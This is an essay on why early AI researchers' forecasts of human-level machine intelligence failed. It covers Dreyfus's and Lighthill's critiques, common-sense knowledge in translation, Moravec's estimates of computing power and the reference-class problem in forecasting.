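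According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the first chess programmers assumed that a program's skill lay mainly in how it scored positions. They learned from experiment that a program usually went wrong because it had never examined the right line of play. Newell once suggested that a program should occasionally search at random for moves that sacrifice the queen. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) is the best-known early critique of the field, objected that it should look for a queen sacrifice when one is relevant, but nobody knew how to write a rule for that.

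### Small, artificial problems

Determining which facts are relevant is an even bigger problem outside games. Suppose a program reasons by trying facts in sequences of three. With 30 facts there are 27,000 sequences, which a computer can work through quickly. With 3,000 facts there are 27 billion. A hundred times as many facts therefore require a million times as much work, nearly all of it on combinations that have nothing to do with the question.

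In a small problem, the programmer can also do the hardest part without noticing. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a planning program for logic puzzles that had twelve rules for transforming formulas, eight of which they classed as essential. The program first solved a simplified puzzle using only the essential rules, then used that solution as a plan for the full one. Dreyfus pointed out that deciding what is essential takes insight, and that the programmers had made that decision before the program ran. A program could perhaps have sorted these particular rules by measuring how much each one changes a formula, but everyday problems rarely have such a measure.

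Small problems also hide ambiguity in language. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from about 1970, could respond sensibly when told to pick up a big red block. Armstrong and colleagues describe its vocabulary as a set of suggestive labels that the program could not have applied in a more general environment. In a world that contains only blocks, "pick up" can only mean "lift", but in ordinary English it can also mean learning a language, catching a cold or paying a bill.

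The researchers knew that their problems were artificial. Samuel recalled that most papers in the field's standard 1963 anthology dealt with "toy" problems, chosen because they required new principles but were defined well enough to measure progress. In 1962 he had expected work on such problems to decline, but by 1983 he valued them more highly, partly because researchers often cannot control everything that matters in a real problem. Geneticists study fruit flies for similar reasons, and McCarthy noted that a Soviet computer scientist had called chess the fruit fly of AI.

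It was reasonable to study toy problems, but a mistake to treat a solution to one as a partial solution to the real problem. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found it growing explosively and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," he recalled in a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser.

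### Common sense and language

Translation had one of the earliest successes. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that replaced words one at a time, and many of them felt that a complete system was just around the corner. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had worked on the problem himself, explained in a 1960 survey why it was not. Dreyfus quotes his argument at length. It concerns a short passage in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." The argument has five steps:

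1. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play.
2. Neither the grammar nor a dictionary settles which one the writer meant.
3. Readers choose the enclosure at once, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
4. A translation program would need countless facts of this kind, and the idea of giving it a universal encyclopedia is "utterly chimerical".
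5. So fully automatic translation of high quality is unattainable, and not only in the near future.

Researchers call such facts about objects, people and events common-sense knowledge. Nearly everybody knows them, and hardly anybody writes them down. A programmer could add a rule for boxes and pens, but Bar-Hillel expected any such rule to fail on the next example. Dreyfus added that storing all the facts would not be enough, because the program would still have to find the right one.

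What a phrase means also depends on the goals of the people talking. Dreyfus's example was "stand near me", which might mean pressing close if an adult says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away if one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, where the United States developed nuclear weapons.

Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his time. The last step of his argument is weaker, because it assumes that people would have to enter the facts themselves. He saw that a machine might learn them instead, and he did not believe that one could consistently produce high-quality translations unless its program enabled it to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word".

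Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in the ten years after the mechanical dictionary. In 1966 an advisory committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of this. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

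### The wrong scale of difficulty

Many early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellect. In a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck said somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

Chess and theorem proving turned out to be easier for computers than recognising a face or walking across a room, roughly the reverse of what people find. Armstrong and colleagues define Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, as the principle that high-level reasoning takes very little computation while the low-level skills of sensing and moving take an enormous amount. They note that nobody had recognised this in 1955. It was natural to assume that the tasks people find easy would also be easy for computers,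 and that a machine able to prove theorems would soon be able to see and walk.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the machinery so good that people don't notice it working. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with visible effort. Papert similarly wrote that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate receptors in his retina. If people are unaware of most of the work involved in seeing, they will underestimate how much of it a programmer has to reproduce.

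How hard a task is for a machine also depends on the surroundings. By the early 1970s, automatic systems could land aircraft. McCarthy explained that these systems relied on radio signals for the aircraft's exact position and on a straight, cleared runway. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a machine would have to find the strip visually and detect cows, potholes and mud. He thought that driving in uncontrolled traffic was harder still. The first driverless taxis opened to the general public only in 2020, 23 years after a computer beat the world chess champion.

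These mistakes made the forecasts systematically too optimistic. Anyone who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would have concluded from the Logic Theorist that computers had already done most of the difficult work.

### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the general case. Bar-Hillel described it in translation research without using the name. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and concluded that only a few remained, but they had solved "just the simplest ones", and the rest were very hard. Dreyfus extended the criticism to the whole field. When Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the 1963 anthology, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to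 the moon. The term "first-step fallacy" was in print by 1982, in a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes.

Some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and later aircraft flew much further using the same basic principles of lift and control. An early success is good evidence for a later one if the remaining work is the same kind as the work already done and the resources it needs grow slowly enough for people to supply them.

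A researcher can find out early how a program's running time grows by trying it on problems of several intermediate sizes. Suppose a program solves a five-step problem in one second. If its time grows in proportion to the number of steps, a 40-step problem will take eight seconds. If each extra step doubles the time, the same problem will take about 1,100 years. The five-step result is the same in both cases, but a ten-step problem would take two seconds in the first case and 32 in the second.

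It is hard to tell whether the remaining work is of the same kind as the work already done, but it helps to check what the programmer supplied. If a person has to choose the relevant facts for a program, the program's success is not progress towards choosing them automatically.

In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, still relied mainly on search. The early success was therefore a real first step within chess, although progress took much longer than Simon expected. The fallacy was to assume that progress in chess would lead to general intelligence.

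### Dreyfus's report for RAND

Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon, according to Brey (2001). Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. His argument was roughly this:

1. Research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had slowed or stalled, in most cases after quick early successes.
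2. People avoid the obstacles that stopped the programs. They make use of things at the edge of their attention, they see what is essential in a problem, and they tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires.
3. Researchers had no good reason to believe that people do this by unconscious step-by-step calculation.
4. A digital computer can handle only separate, unambiguous pieces of information, so it cannot cope with open-ended situations.
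5. Success on formal problems therefore does not carry over to everyday ones, and significant progress on those must wait for a different kind of computer.

The evidence of a slowdown was fairly good. Herbert Gelernter, who built the geometry prover, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine had done so by 1963. In chess, the only improvement Dreyfus could find in nine years was that a program could now play on a full board instead of only a small one, though it still played badly.

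Papert answered that Dreyfus had no measure of progress and relied on old papers from anthologies. He argued that researchers turn to specialised problems as a field matures, just as aircraft engineers no longer build and fly whole aeroplanes by themselves, and that an outsider may mistake this for stagnation. He could also point to an embarrassing defeat for Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess" and then lost to one by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, in a game Papert had arranged, before his next paper on the subject appeared in September 1967. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near".

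Dreyfus illustrated how people think with the spoken commentary of a chess player who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then calculated what would follow from various moves. Dreyfus argued that the player had not checked the pieces one by one, even unconsciously, because if he had been calculating quickly and accurately without knowing it, he would have had no reason to switch to slow, conscious calculation halfway through.

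Dreyfus found more support in Newell and Simon's own comparison of a person with the General Problem Solver. They found five discrepancies between the program's steps and what the person said while solving the same logic problem. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. Newell and Simon thought they could add this ability. Dreyfus compared them to the ancient astronomers who kept adding circles to a wrong model of the planets.

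Papert replied that it does not matter how thinking feels. Samuel's checkers program beat good players using a simple procedure that nobody would mistake for human thought. This answers Dreyfus if the aim is to build a machine that gets results, but it does not support Newell and Simon's theory that people think in much the same way as their programs.

Dreyfus used betting on horses to illustrate how open-ended real situations are. A machine could consider each horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the race might depend on whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey had just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that considered every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert agreed that the machine would sometimes do worse, but pointed out that people miss things too. Dreyfus was holding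 the machine to a higher standard than people by requiring it to be infallible rather than just intelligent.

Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure could work. Dreyfus also ignored the size of computers. According to Papert, Dreyfus's theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". For example, Dreyfus thought checkers was easier than chess because a program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. With seven legal moves per turn and 1,000 positions examined per second, that search would take 2.5 million years.

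Dreyfus was still right about a good deal. He doubted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, and saw that progress in several areas depended on recognising patterns. He also warned that researchers might learn nothing about understanding English from the rules of thumb used in theorem proving. For the short term, he recommended that people and computers work together, with the person picking out the interesting part of a problem and the computer calculating the details.

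Dreyfus was wrong about computers in general. Armstrong and colleagues noted that by 2014 digital machines could beat every human at chess, translate most passages at least understandably, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably and thinks he often used "digital computer" to mean one using the symbolic methods of the time. But Dreyfus wrote that machines able to handle everyday activities "could not be digital computers", and he looked forward to "non-digital automata" in the long run.

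Yet his own report contained a possible solution. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, but dismissed this as useless because nobody knew the equations that describe the brain and solving them would take far too long. He did not consider that a much cruder imitation of a network of neurons might be enough.

### Lighthill's survey and McCarthy's reply

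In Britain, the criticism came from the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, had asked him to review the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The council published it in a symposium, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments by four other scientists, including Michie.

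Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the central nervous system, and a "bridge" between them consisting mainly of building robots. He approved of automation in principle but thought the bridge was worth funding only if it helped the work on either side, and he concluded that it had not. General methods had run into the combinatorial explosion, and programs succeeded only when programmers supplied detailed knowledge of the subject. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon the bridge, automation would become ordinary engineering, and the study of the nervous system would merge with psychology and neurobiology.

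McCarthy replied that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main purpose, which was to study information and problem solving in their own right. He argued that chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If so, AI has a subject of its own, and its value does not depend on what it does for engineers or biologists. This is a good answer to Lighthill's classification, but it does not show that the research was succeeding.

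McCarthy also denied that the combinatorial explosion was a recent disappointment. He said researchers had recognised it from the beginning and that a heuristic was by definition a way to reduce it, though he admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics. He thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty in supplying detailed knowledge, which was that nobody yet knew how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. Most researchers expected to have to solve this before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves.

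In his review, McCarthy complained of the field's "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and reports the feat without explaining how the program works. He also explained some of the failed forecasts. Every so often, a researcher invented a general scheme that would supposedly solve any problem once someone added the relevant knowledge. Researchers who invented two such schemes, including the General Problem Solver, believed in them strongly enough to publish dated predictions. McCarthy wrote that the goals might have been achieved if these researchers had been right about their schemes. He wished that such people would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

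He was not always cautious himself. He had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the best program that year.

The British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Lighthill was right that the general methods of 1973 did not scale up, but he wrongly expected researchers to give up on general methods by 1998. The most capable systems of the 2020s are far more general than anything he reviewed.

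### Could a careful reader have known?

Armstrong and colleagues think that a reader in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt Dreyfus, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts, and philosophy, apart from logic, had contributed little to AI. But he seemed to know the research well, and many of his claims about human thought could be tested. They conclude that the experts should at least have accepted that he might be right, and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty continued.

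Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read Dreyfus's report, which he found largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He also thinks AI researchers hardly responded to it and often misrepresented it when they did. Papert's reply is a partial exception because it is long and quotes Dreyfus extensively, though its tone is as hostile as Dreyfus's.

Readers also had to tell good critics from bad ones, and someone who had started with Mortimer Taube might reasonably have skipped Dreyfus. Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that machine intelligence conflicts with Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the same theorem would not rule out intelligence in a brain.

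When Armstrong posted the case study online as *AI prediction case study 2*, a commenter called Dreyfus a stopped clock, arguing that if he answers "never" to every question about AI, one correct answer proves nothing. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given correct explanations. This matters because a person who always says "never" does not need to know why programs mistranslate sentences. But the explanations support only part of what Dreyfus concluded, because they were good reasons to expect the methods of 1965 to fail but poor reasons to expect the same of every later method.

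Even without Dreyfus's philosophy, readers could see that the founders' dates were doubtful. The arithmetic of chess and Bar-Hillel's example were public, and some shorter forecasts had already failed, including Gelernter's and a 1957 claim that a machine would read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Bar-Hillel, who collected such claims, then passed on an estimate of five years for a versatile print reader, which was also wrong. A careful reader in 1965 could have known from this evidence that twenty years was too confident, but not whether human-level machine intelligence would arrive in fifty years, in a hundred or never.

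### How learned systems got past the obstacles

In a later essay, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted two early schools of AI. One modeled intelligence on problem solving and used logic. The other modeled it on learning, used statistics and tried to simulate networks of neurons. The methods that eventually overcame most of these obstacles came from the second school.

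A modern neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the desired result and changes the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples, so nobody has to write the rules the network ends up using.

In games, learning provides the sense of relevance that programmers could not write down. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so looking eight moves ahead means about 10¹⁹ positions. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its neural networks had learned from human games and self-play which moves were promising and which positions were good, so it needed to search only a tiny part of the possibilities. The combinatorial explosion still prevents any computer from searching all of Go, but AlphaGo showed that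 a machine can play better than people without doing so.

Networks trained on language learn to predict missing or following words in huge collections of text. To do this well, a network has to learn a lot about the things people write about, including their rough sizes. Its internal representation of "pen" also changes with the surrounding words. Current language models easily interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence, although nobody has given them a list of toy-box sizes. He was therefore wrong that no imaginable program could handle it, although he correctly argued that a good translator would have to learn.

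Networks also learn their own features for recognising images. In 1960 Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser called this the most important kind of learning and reported that no program could do it. Dreyfus quoted them and thought even their view too optimistic, because he doubted that people recognise things by checking lists of features.

Dreyfus was wrong to assume that a machine made of exact parts could deal only with exact meanings. A neural network on a digital computer represents a word or an image as thousands of exact numbers, which together can express vague similarities and degrees of likelihood. Papert had seen the flaw in 1968, when he noted that a definite symbol can stand for an indefinite number.

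Most of the limits critics found were limits of one method, writing every rule and fact by hand. That method did fail for roughly the reasons Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus gave, and the founders' forecasts depended on it. Among the early researchers, Samuel came closest to naming the remedy. In 1983 he wrote that people and machines would not communicate well until researchers treated communication as a learning problem, and he pointed out that nobody stores a language in a child's brain.

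The field had moved away from machine learning. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks cannot do certain things, and according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for network research fell to almost nothing. More money for learning research would have helped, but the founders' predictions probably still would not have come true on time, because the networks that eventually succeeded needed far more examples and computing power than anyone had in 1970.

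## How far the computers of the time fell short

The founders' computers, as well as their methods, may have held them back. The machines were very weak by later standards, and some researchers came to think that this was the main reason for the field's slow progress. Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, estimated in 1976 that a typical AI laboratory's computer had about a millionth of the processing power of a human brain. If he was right, even with very good programs the founders would have missed their deadlines, at least for tasks such as seeing.

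### Memory and speed

| Computer | Working memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 701 (1952) | 73,728 bits | 16,000 additions a second |
| IBM 704 (1954), with the largest memory | 1.18 million bits | 42,000 whole-number or 12,000 floating-point additions a second |
| PDP-10 (late 1960s) | 9.4 million bits | About 1 million instructions a second |
| Shakey's computer (1970) | More than 7 million bits | Unknown |
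| Largest standard computer on sale in 1970 | 36 million bits | Unknown |

The IBM 701 kept its data in 72 cathode-ray tubes of 1,024 bits each, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Catches Up*. Customers could expand the 704's memory from 4,096 words to as many as 32,768. The US Army Ballistic Research Laboratories' *IBM 704* (1961) lists dozens of installations, many of which had only 8,192 words.

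The figures for Shakey and for the largest computer on sale come from Darrach, an unreliable reporter, but his figure for Shakey is plausible. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) records that the robot's team replaced its old computer with a PDP-10 for the version of Shakey it completed in 1971. Darrach's figure of 7 million bits is about right for a PDP-10.

Estimates of the brain are much less certain. Shannon put the number of neurons at ten billion in 1963 and Moravec at 40 billion in 1976, while the current figure, which Muehlhauser cites, is 86 billion. Darrach gave a trillion bits as "one estimate" of the brain's capacity. A higher number now seems more likely, because the brain probably stores most of what it knows in the roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. At a few bits each, these would hold several hundred trillion bits. Nobody knows how much of this capacity a machine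 would need to be as intelligent as a person. Even on Darrach's lower figure, the largest 704 had about a millionth of the brain's memory.

### Minsky's estimates

The Dartmouth proposal had described programming as a bigger obstacle than hardware, and this remained a common view. Shakey's designers wrote in 1966 that technology would "sooner or later" provide small, powerful computers, and that in the meantime they would learn to program the big ones.

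In 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 might possibly match people in fairly broad areas, "just provided it had a larger memory". He called its way of doing one thing at a time crude, but he did not say that it would need to be faster.

A small language model of the 2020s gives a rough test of this remark. To produce each word or part of a word, a model with a billion adjustable values needs about a billion multiplications and a billion additions. By BRL's timings, a 704 would take about 0.3 milliseconds for one of each, so it would need three and a half days per word. It would also need about 3,400 times the largest memory IBM sold for it, if each value took up four bits. Minsky was therefore right that more memory would let a 704 do a great deal in principle, but it would take ten weeks to produce a sentence of 20 words. (A phone from 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast as a 704, according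 to a comparison that Muehlhauser cites.)

In 1968 Minsky published an estimate that about 100,000 pieces of knowledge would let a machine behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He said that readers who were not convinced could multiply these figures by ten.

If each piece of knowledge takes up 1,000 bits, which is a guess, a million pieces would need a billion bits, about 143 times the memory of Shakey's computer. If memory doubled every two years, computers like Shakey's could have held a million pieces by about 1984 and ten million by about 1991. Both dates are earlier than the deadline of Minsky's 1967 forecast, so on his own figures he had little reason to think that small memories would hold the field back.

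### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared AI with the history of flight. With a weak engine, an aircraft that will leave the ground is extremely hard to design, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can then improve the design by experiment. Moravec thought that AI researchers were wasting effort searching for efficient methods that might not exist.

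He estimated the gap in two ways. The first was based on human vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so an image has about a million points.
2. The visual part of the brain is thick enough for about 1,000 layers, each of which applies a simple operation, such as finding edges, to every point.
3. The eye can process about ten images a second, so the visual system performs about 10 billion of these operations a second.
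4. A PDP-10 takes at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million points, which is 6,250 a second.
5. The visual system is therefore about 1.6 million times as fast.

Moravec then reduced this to about 100,000, because a computer would not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

Moravec's second method measured, in bits, how many different states a system could reach in a second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than 10 million bits a second. If each of the brain's 40 billion neurons can switch between firing and not firing 1,000 times a second, the brain reaches 40 trillion bits a second. That is four million times the PDP-10's maximum, which Moravec rounded to "about a million".

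The two results are close, but the second depends heavily on what one counts. Moravec noted that if engineers could rewire a computer's 100,000 or so components for each task, the same parts might reach a trillion bits a second, only 40 times less than the brain. A researcher who shared a PDP-10 with others and used a slow programming language might get 10,000 bits a second, four billion times less than the brain.

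In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a later version of the essay, Moravec (1978) claimed that early researchers had widely suspected that their machines were too small, but that the field had since swept the problem "under the rug". He blamed wishful thinking and a fear of losing funding. He offered no evidence for these motives, but AI laboratories were not using the fastest computers. A PDP-10 had cost about half a million dollars when new, while the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast and cost around $10 million.

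Chess gave him some evidence that speed mattered. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as the ones earlier chess programs had used.

### The date Moravec drew from it

Moravec estimated that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as cheap processors spread to cars and washing machines, and another tenfold in the five years after that. In 1976 a million dollars could buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. If costs fell a thousandfold as he expected, a million dollars in 1986 would buy the equivalent of a million of these computers, and so hardware equal to a human brain.

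This date was only for the hardware, although in the 1978 version Moravec thought that such a system might make human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade".

Moravec was too optimistic even about the hardware, because he assumed that progress would suddenly speed up. In a book published two decades later, Moravec (1998) wrote that computer power had doubled every two years until the end of the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement on 1976 would have taken until about 1992. By 1998 he was predicting a different milestone: in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he expected cheap machines to have the hardware needed to match the brain in the 2020s.

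### Could a slow computer have shown the way?

McCarthy's computer files contain a reply to Moravec, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (May 1976). It is unsigned, but McCarthy probably wrote it, since the file has his initials. The writer doubted that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times as powerful. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

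Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. The reply called this "simply false" and proposed a test. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could perform all 1,000 operations on a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 model would need about nine hours. If researchers lacked only speed, someone should have been able to show a program that understood a single picture after running overnight.

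This is a strong objection, and it shows that researchers in 1976 lacked the right programs as well as the computing power. But it leaves out how people eventually obtained those programs, by training networks on huge numbers of pictures. At nine hours per picture, a KL-10 would have taken about 1,000 years to go through a million pictures once. Slow computers therefore made good vision programs impossible to find by training, as well as slow to run.

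Moravec later conceded in the essay *Ripples and Puddles* that it could seem plausible that existing hardware was sufficient for reasoning, but he called the claim "preposterous for sensing" because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

### A forecast that someone could have made in 1970

A careful reader of *Life* in 1970 could have made a similar calculation for memory:

1. Darrach put the brain at a trillion bits and Shakey's computer at about 7 million. The brain therefore had about 143,000 times as much memory.
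2. Computers would need to double their memory about 17 times to catch up, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072.
3. The largest standard computer of 1970 had 488 times the memory of the 701 of 1952. That is almost nine doublings in 18 years, or one every two years.
4. Seventeen doublings would take about 34 years, so a computer like Shakey's would match the brain's memory in about 2004.

The answer depends on the assumptions:

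| Change in assumption | Year of parity |
|---|---|
| None | 2004 |
| Start from the largest computer on sale | 2000 |
| Memory doubles every year | 1987 |
| Memory doubles every three years | 2021 |
| The brain stores 100 trillion bits | 2017 |

The forecast of 2004 was quite good for memory, but no human-level machine appeared that year. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which many home computers at the time could store on a hard disk and large research computers could hold in working memory.

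Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of forecast a non-causal model, because it extends a trend without explaining what drives it. They consider Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, a highly successful example. The memory trend in the 1970 calculation held up well. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a computer with as much memory as a brain would be about as intelligent.

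Memory is only one requirement. Darrach wrote that a computer with more than a trillion bits of storage was already being planned, so on his figures a machine might have matched the brain's capacity within a few years. It would still have been far too slow to use all that information as a brain does. The calculation also ignores the machine's cost, how it would learn and from what data, any of which could delay human-level intelligence well beyond 2004. But if Minsky was right that a few million facts would be enough, a machine could succeed with much less memory than a brain.

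Even this crude estimate would have improved on the founders' forecasts, though it would still have been too early. It is later than any date Simon or Minsky gave, and it falls at the end of the range Good gave in the same year.

### How much does hardware explain?

The history of neural networks is the best evidence that the computers of the time were not powerful enough. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt simulated his perceptron, an early neural network, on an IBM 704 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. According to the Ballistic Research Laboratories, that machine had about 8,000 words of memory, or roughly 300,000 bits. Neural networks first clearly outperformed other methods of recognising objects in photographs in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a major competition. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable values, and training it took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic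 operations, which would have taken a 704 more than a million years.

The machine that Moravec expected to exist in 1986 would have performed about a trillion instructions a second, enough to train AlexNet in about six days. This estimate treats one instruction as one arithmetic operation, which somewhat overstates the PDP-10's arithmetic speed. The actual training took about as long on two graphics cards. Moravec was roughly right about how much computing power a breakthrough in computer vision would require, but he expected that power to become affordable much earlier than it did.

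However, his machine would not have been enough on its own. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which were available only because other researchers had collected them from the internet. It also had many layers, and the method for training such networks became widely known only in 1986. Rosenblatt's simplest networks had a single layer of adjustable values, and the limits that Minsky and Papert proved for them apply however fast the computer is.

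Extra computing power would also have done little for the methods most of the founders preferred. A chess program that examines every move can look only about four moves further ahead on a computer a million times as fast, because of the combinatorial explosion. Researchers who relied on heuristic search therefore had good reason to care more about better programs than faster machines.

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, but outside estimates for the largest AI training runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet needed. The largest runs of 2026 probably used more. Moravec's machine would have needed about 16 million years to complete one of the 2025 runs.

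The brain was also a poor guide to how much computation training would take. At Moravec's rate of 40 trillion bits a second, a brain processes about 4 × 10²² bits in its first 30 years. If one bit counts as one operation, which is a very loose comparison, the largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10,000 times as many. A forecaster who correctly predicted when computers would match the brain's speed could still have been badly wrong about when anyone could afford to train an intelligent machine.

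In 1965 nobody could have known that more computation would eventually work so well, because researchers had not yet trained progressively larger networks and measured how much they improved. Anyone who believed in computing power alone had little evidence except the example of the brain.

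## Whether today's forecasters resemble the pioneers

Today's forecasters have learning methods that work and far more computing power than the founders had, but these advantages do not refute premise 3, the claim that present forecasts are relevantly like the early ones. The founders were predicting the success of their own work, they wanted it to succeed, and their predictions could not be checked for years. If those circumstances caused their error, they could cause it again even though the machines are better.

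### Choosing what to compare

The argument from the founders' failure uses the outside view, which means predicting a case from how similar cases turned out, without reasoning about its details. A family estimating how long a new kitchen will take can add up the days for plumbing, tiling and painting, or ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' figures have the advantage of including delays that nobody plans for. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some fields.

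They add that people who use it rarely justify their choice of similar cases. Suppose the neighbours' kitchens all ran late, but this builder's last five jobs finished on time. The family's kitchen belongs to both groups, so one group suggests it will run late and the other suggests it will finish on time. This is the reference-class problem, which arises because every case belongs to many classes and past frequencies don't determine which class to use.

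The choice matters a great deal for AI, partly because recent forecasters, unlike the pioneers, have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little.

| Reference class | Record | What it suggests about a near date for human-level AI |
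|---|---|---|
| Founders who dated machines with human-level intellect | 7 of 7 forecasts too early | Almost certainly too early |
| Computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll | About 37 of 63 too early | Probably too early |
| AI experts forecasting their own field in 2025 and 2026 | Mostly too slow | If anything, too late |
| Extrapolations of Moore's law | Highly successful | About right, if intelligence follows from the trend |

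Each of these rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven failures in the first come from only three men. The third covers only a year and a half. The last depends mostly on whether the condition after "if" holds. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Computing power did keep growing, but the machine that Moravec thought possible in the 1980s did not appear.

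A reference class is useful if its members share whatever caused the outcome. The founders' programs failed largely because people had to write every rule and fact by hand, which present systems do not require. But a tendency to read too much into early successes comes from the forecasters and could persist whatever method is used.

Armstrong and colleagues divide the cases another way. Some goals need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, and people can predict these quite well. Others need insight, and nobody knows when an insight will come. Their example in 2014 was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 155 years. The outside view would have suggested a long further wait, but Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later. This is a single case, easy to pick with hindsight. Still, a long run of failures is a poor guide to how much longer a problem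 will take once people attack it with a tool that earlier attempts lacked.

### Money and exaggeration

In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that in the days when AI funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If one laboratory won a grant by promising more than it could deliver, the next applicant may have had to promise at least as much.

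Winston's remark explains the founders' dates less well than it seems to. He did not say which years he meant, but some of the histories that Muehlhauser read report a fall in American military funding for AI around 1973. If scarce funding had led researchers to predict early dates for human-level machines, there should have been many such predictions when funding fell, but Muehlhauser found only three in two decades. Researchers may well have exaggerated in other ways, for instance about what a particular program could do. By 1984 senior researchers were publicly warning one another about inflated expectations. Drew McDermott, who chaired a panel on the subject, wanted the field to discipline itself to avoid an "AI winter", and the name stuck. Evidently, a field with strong financial reasons to exaggerate can still become more careful after an embarrassment.

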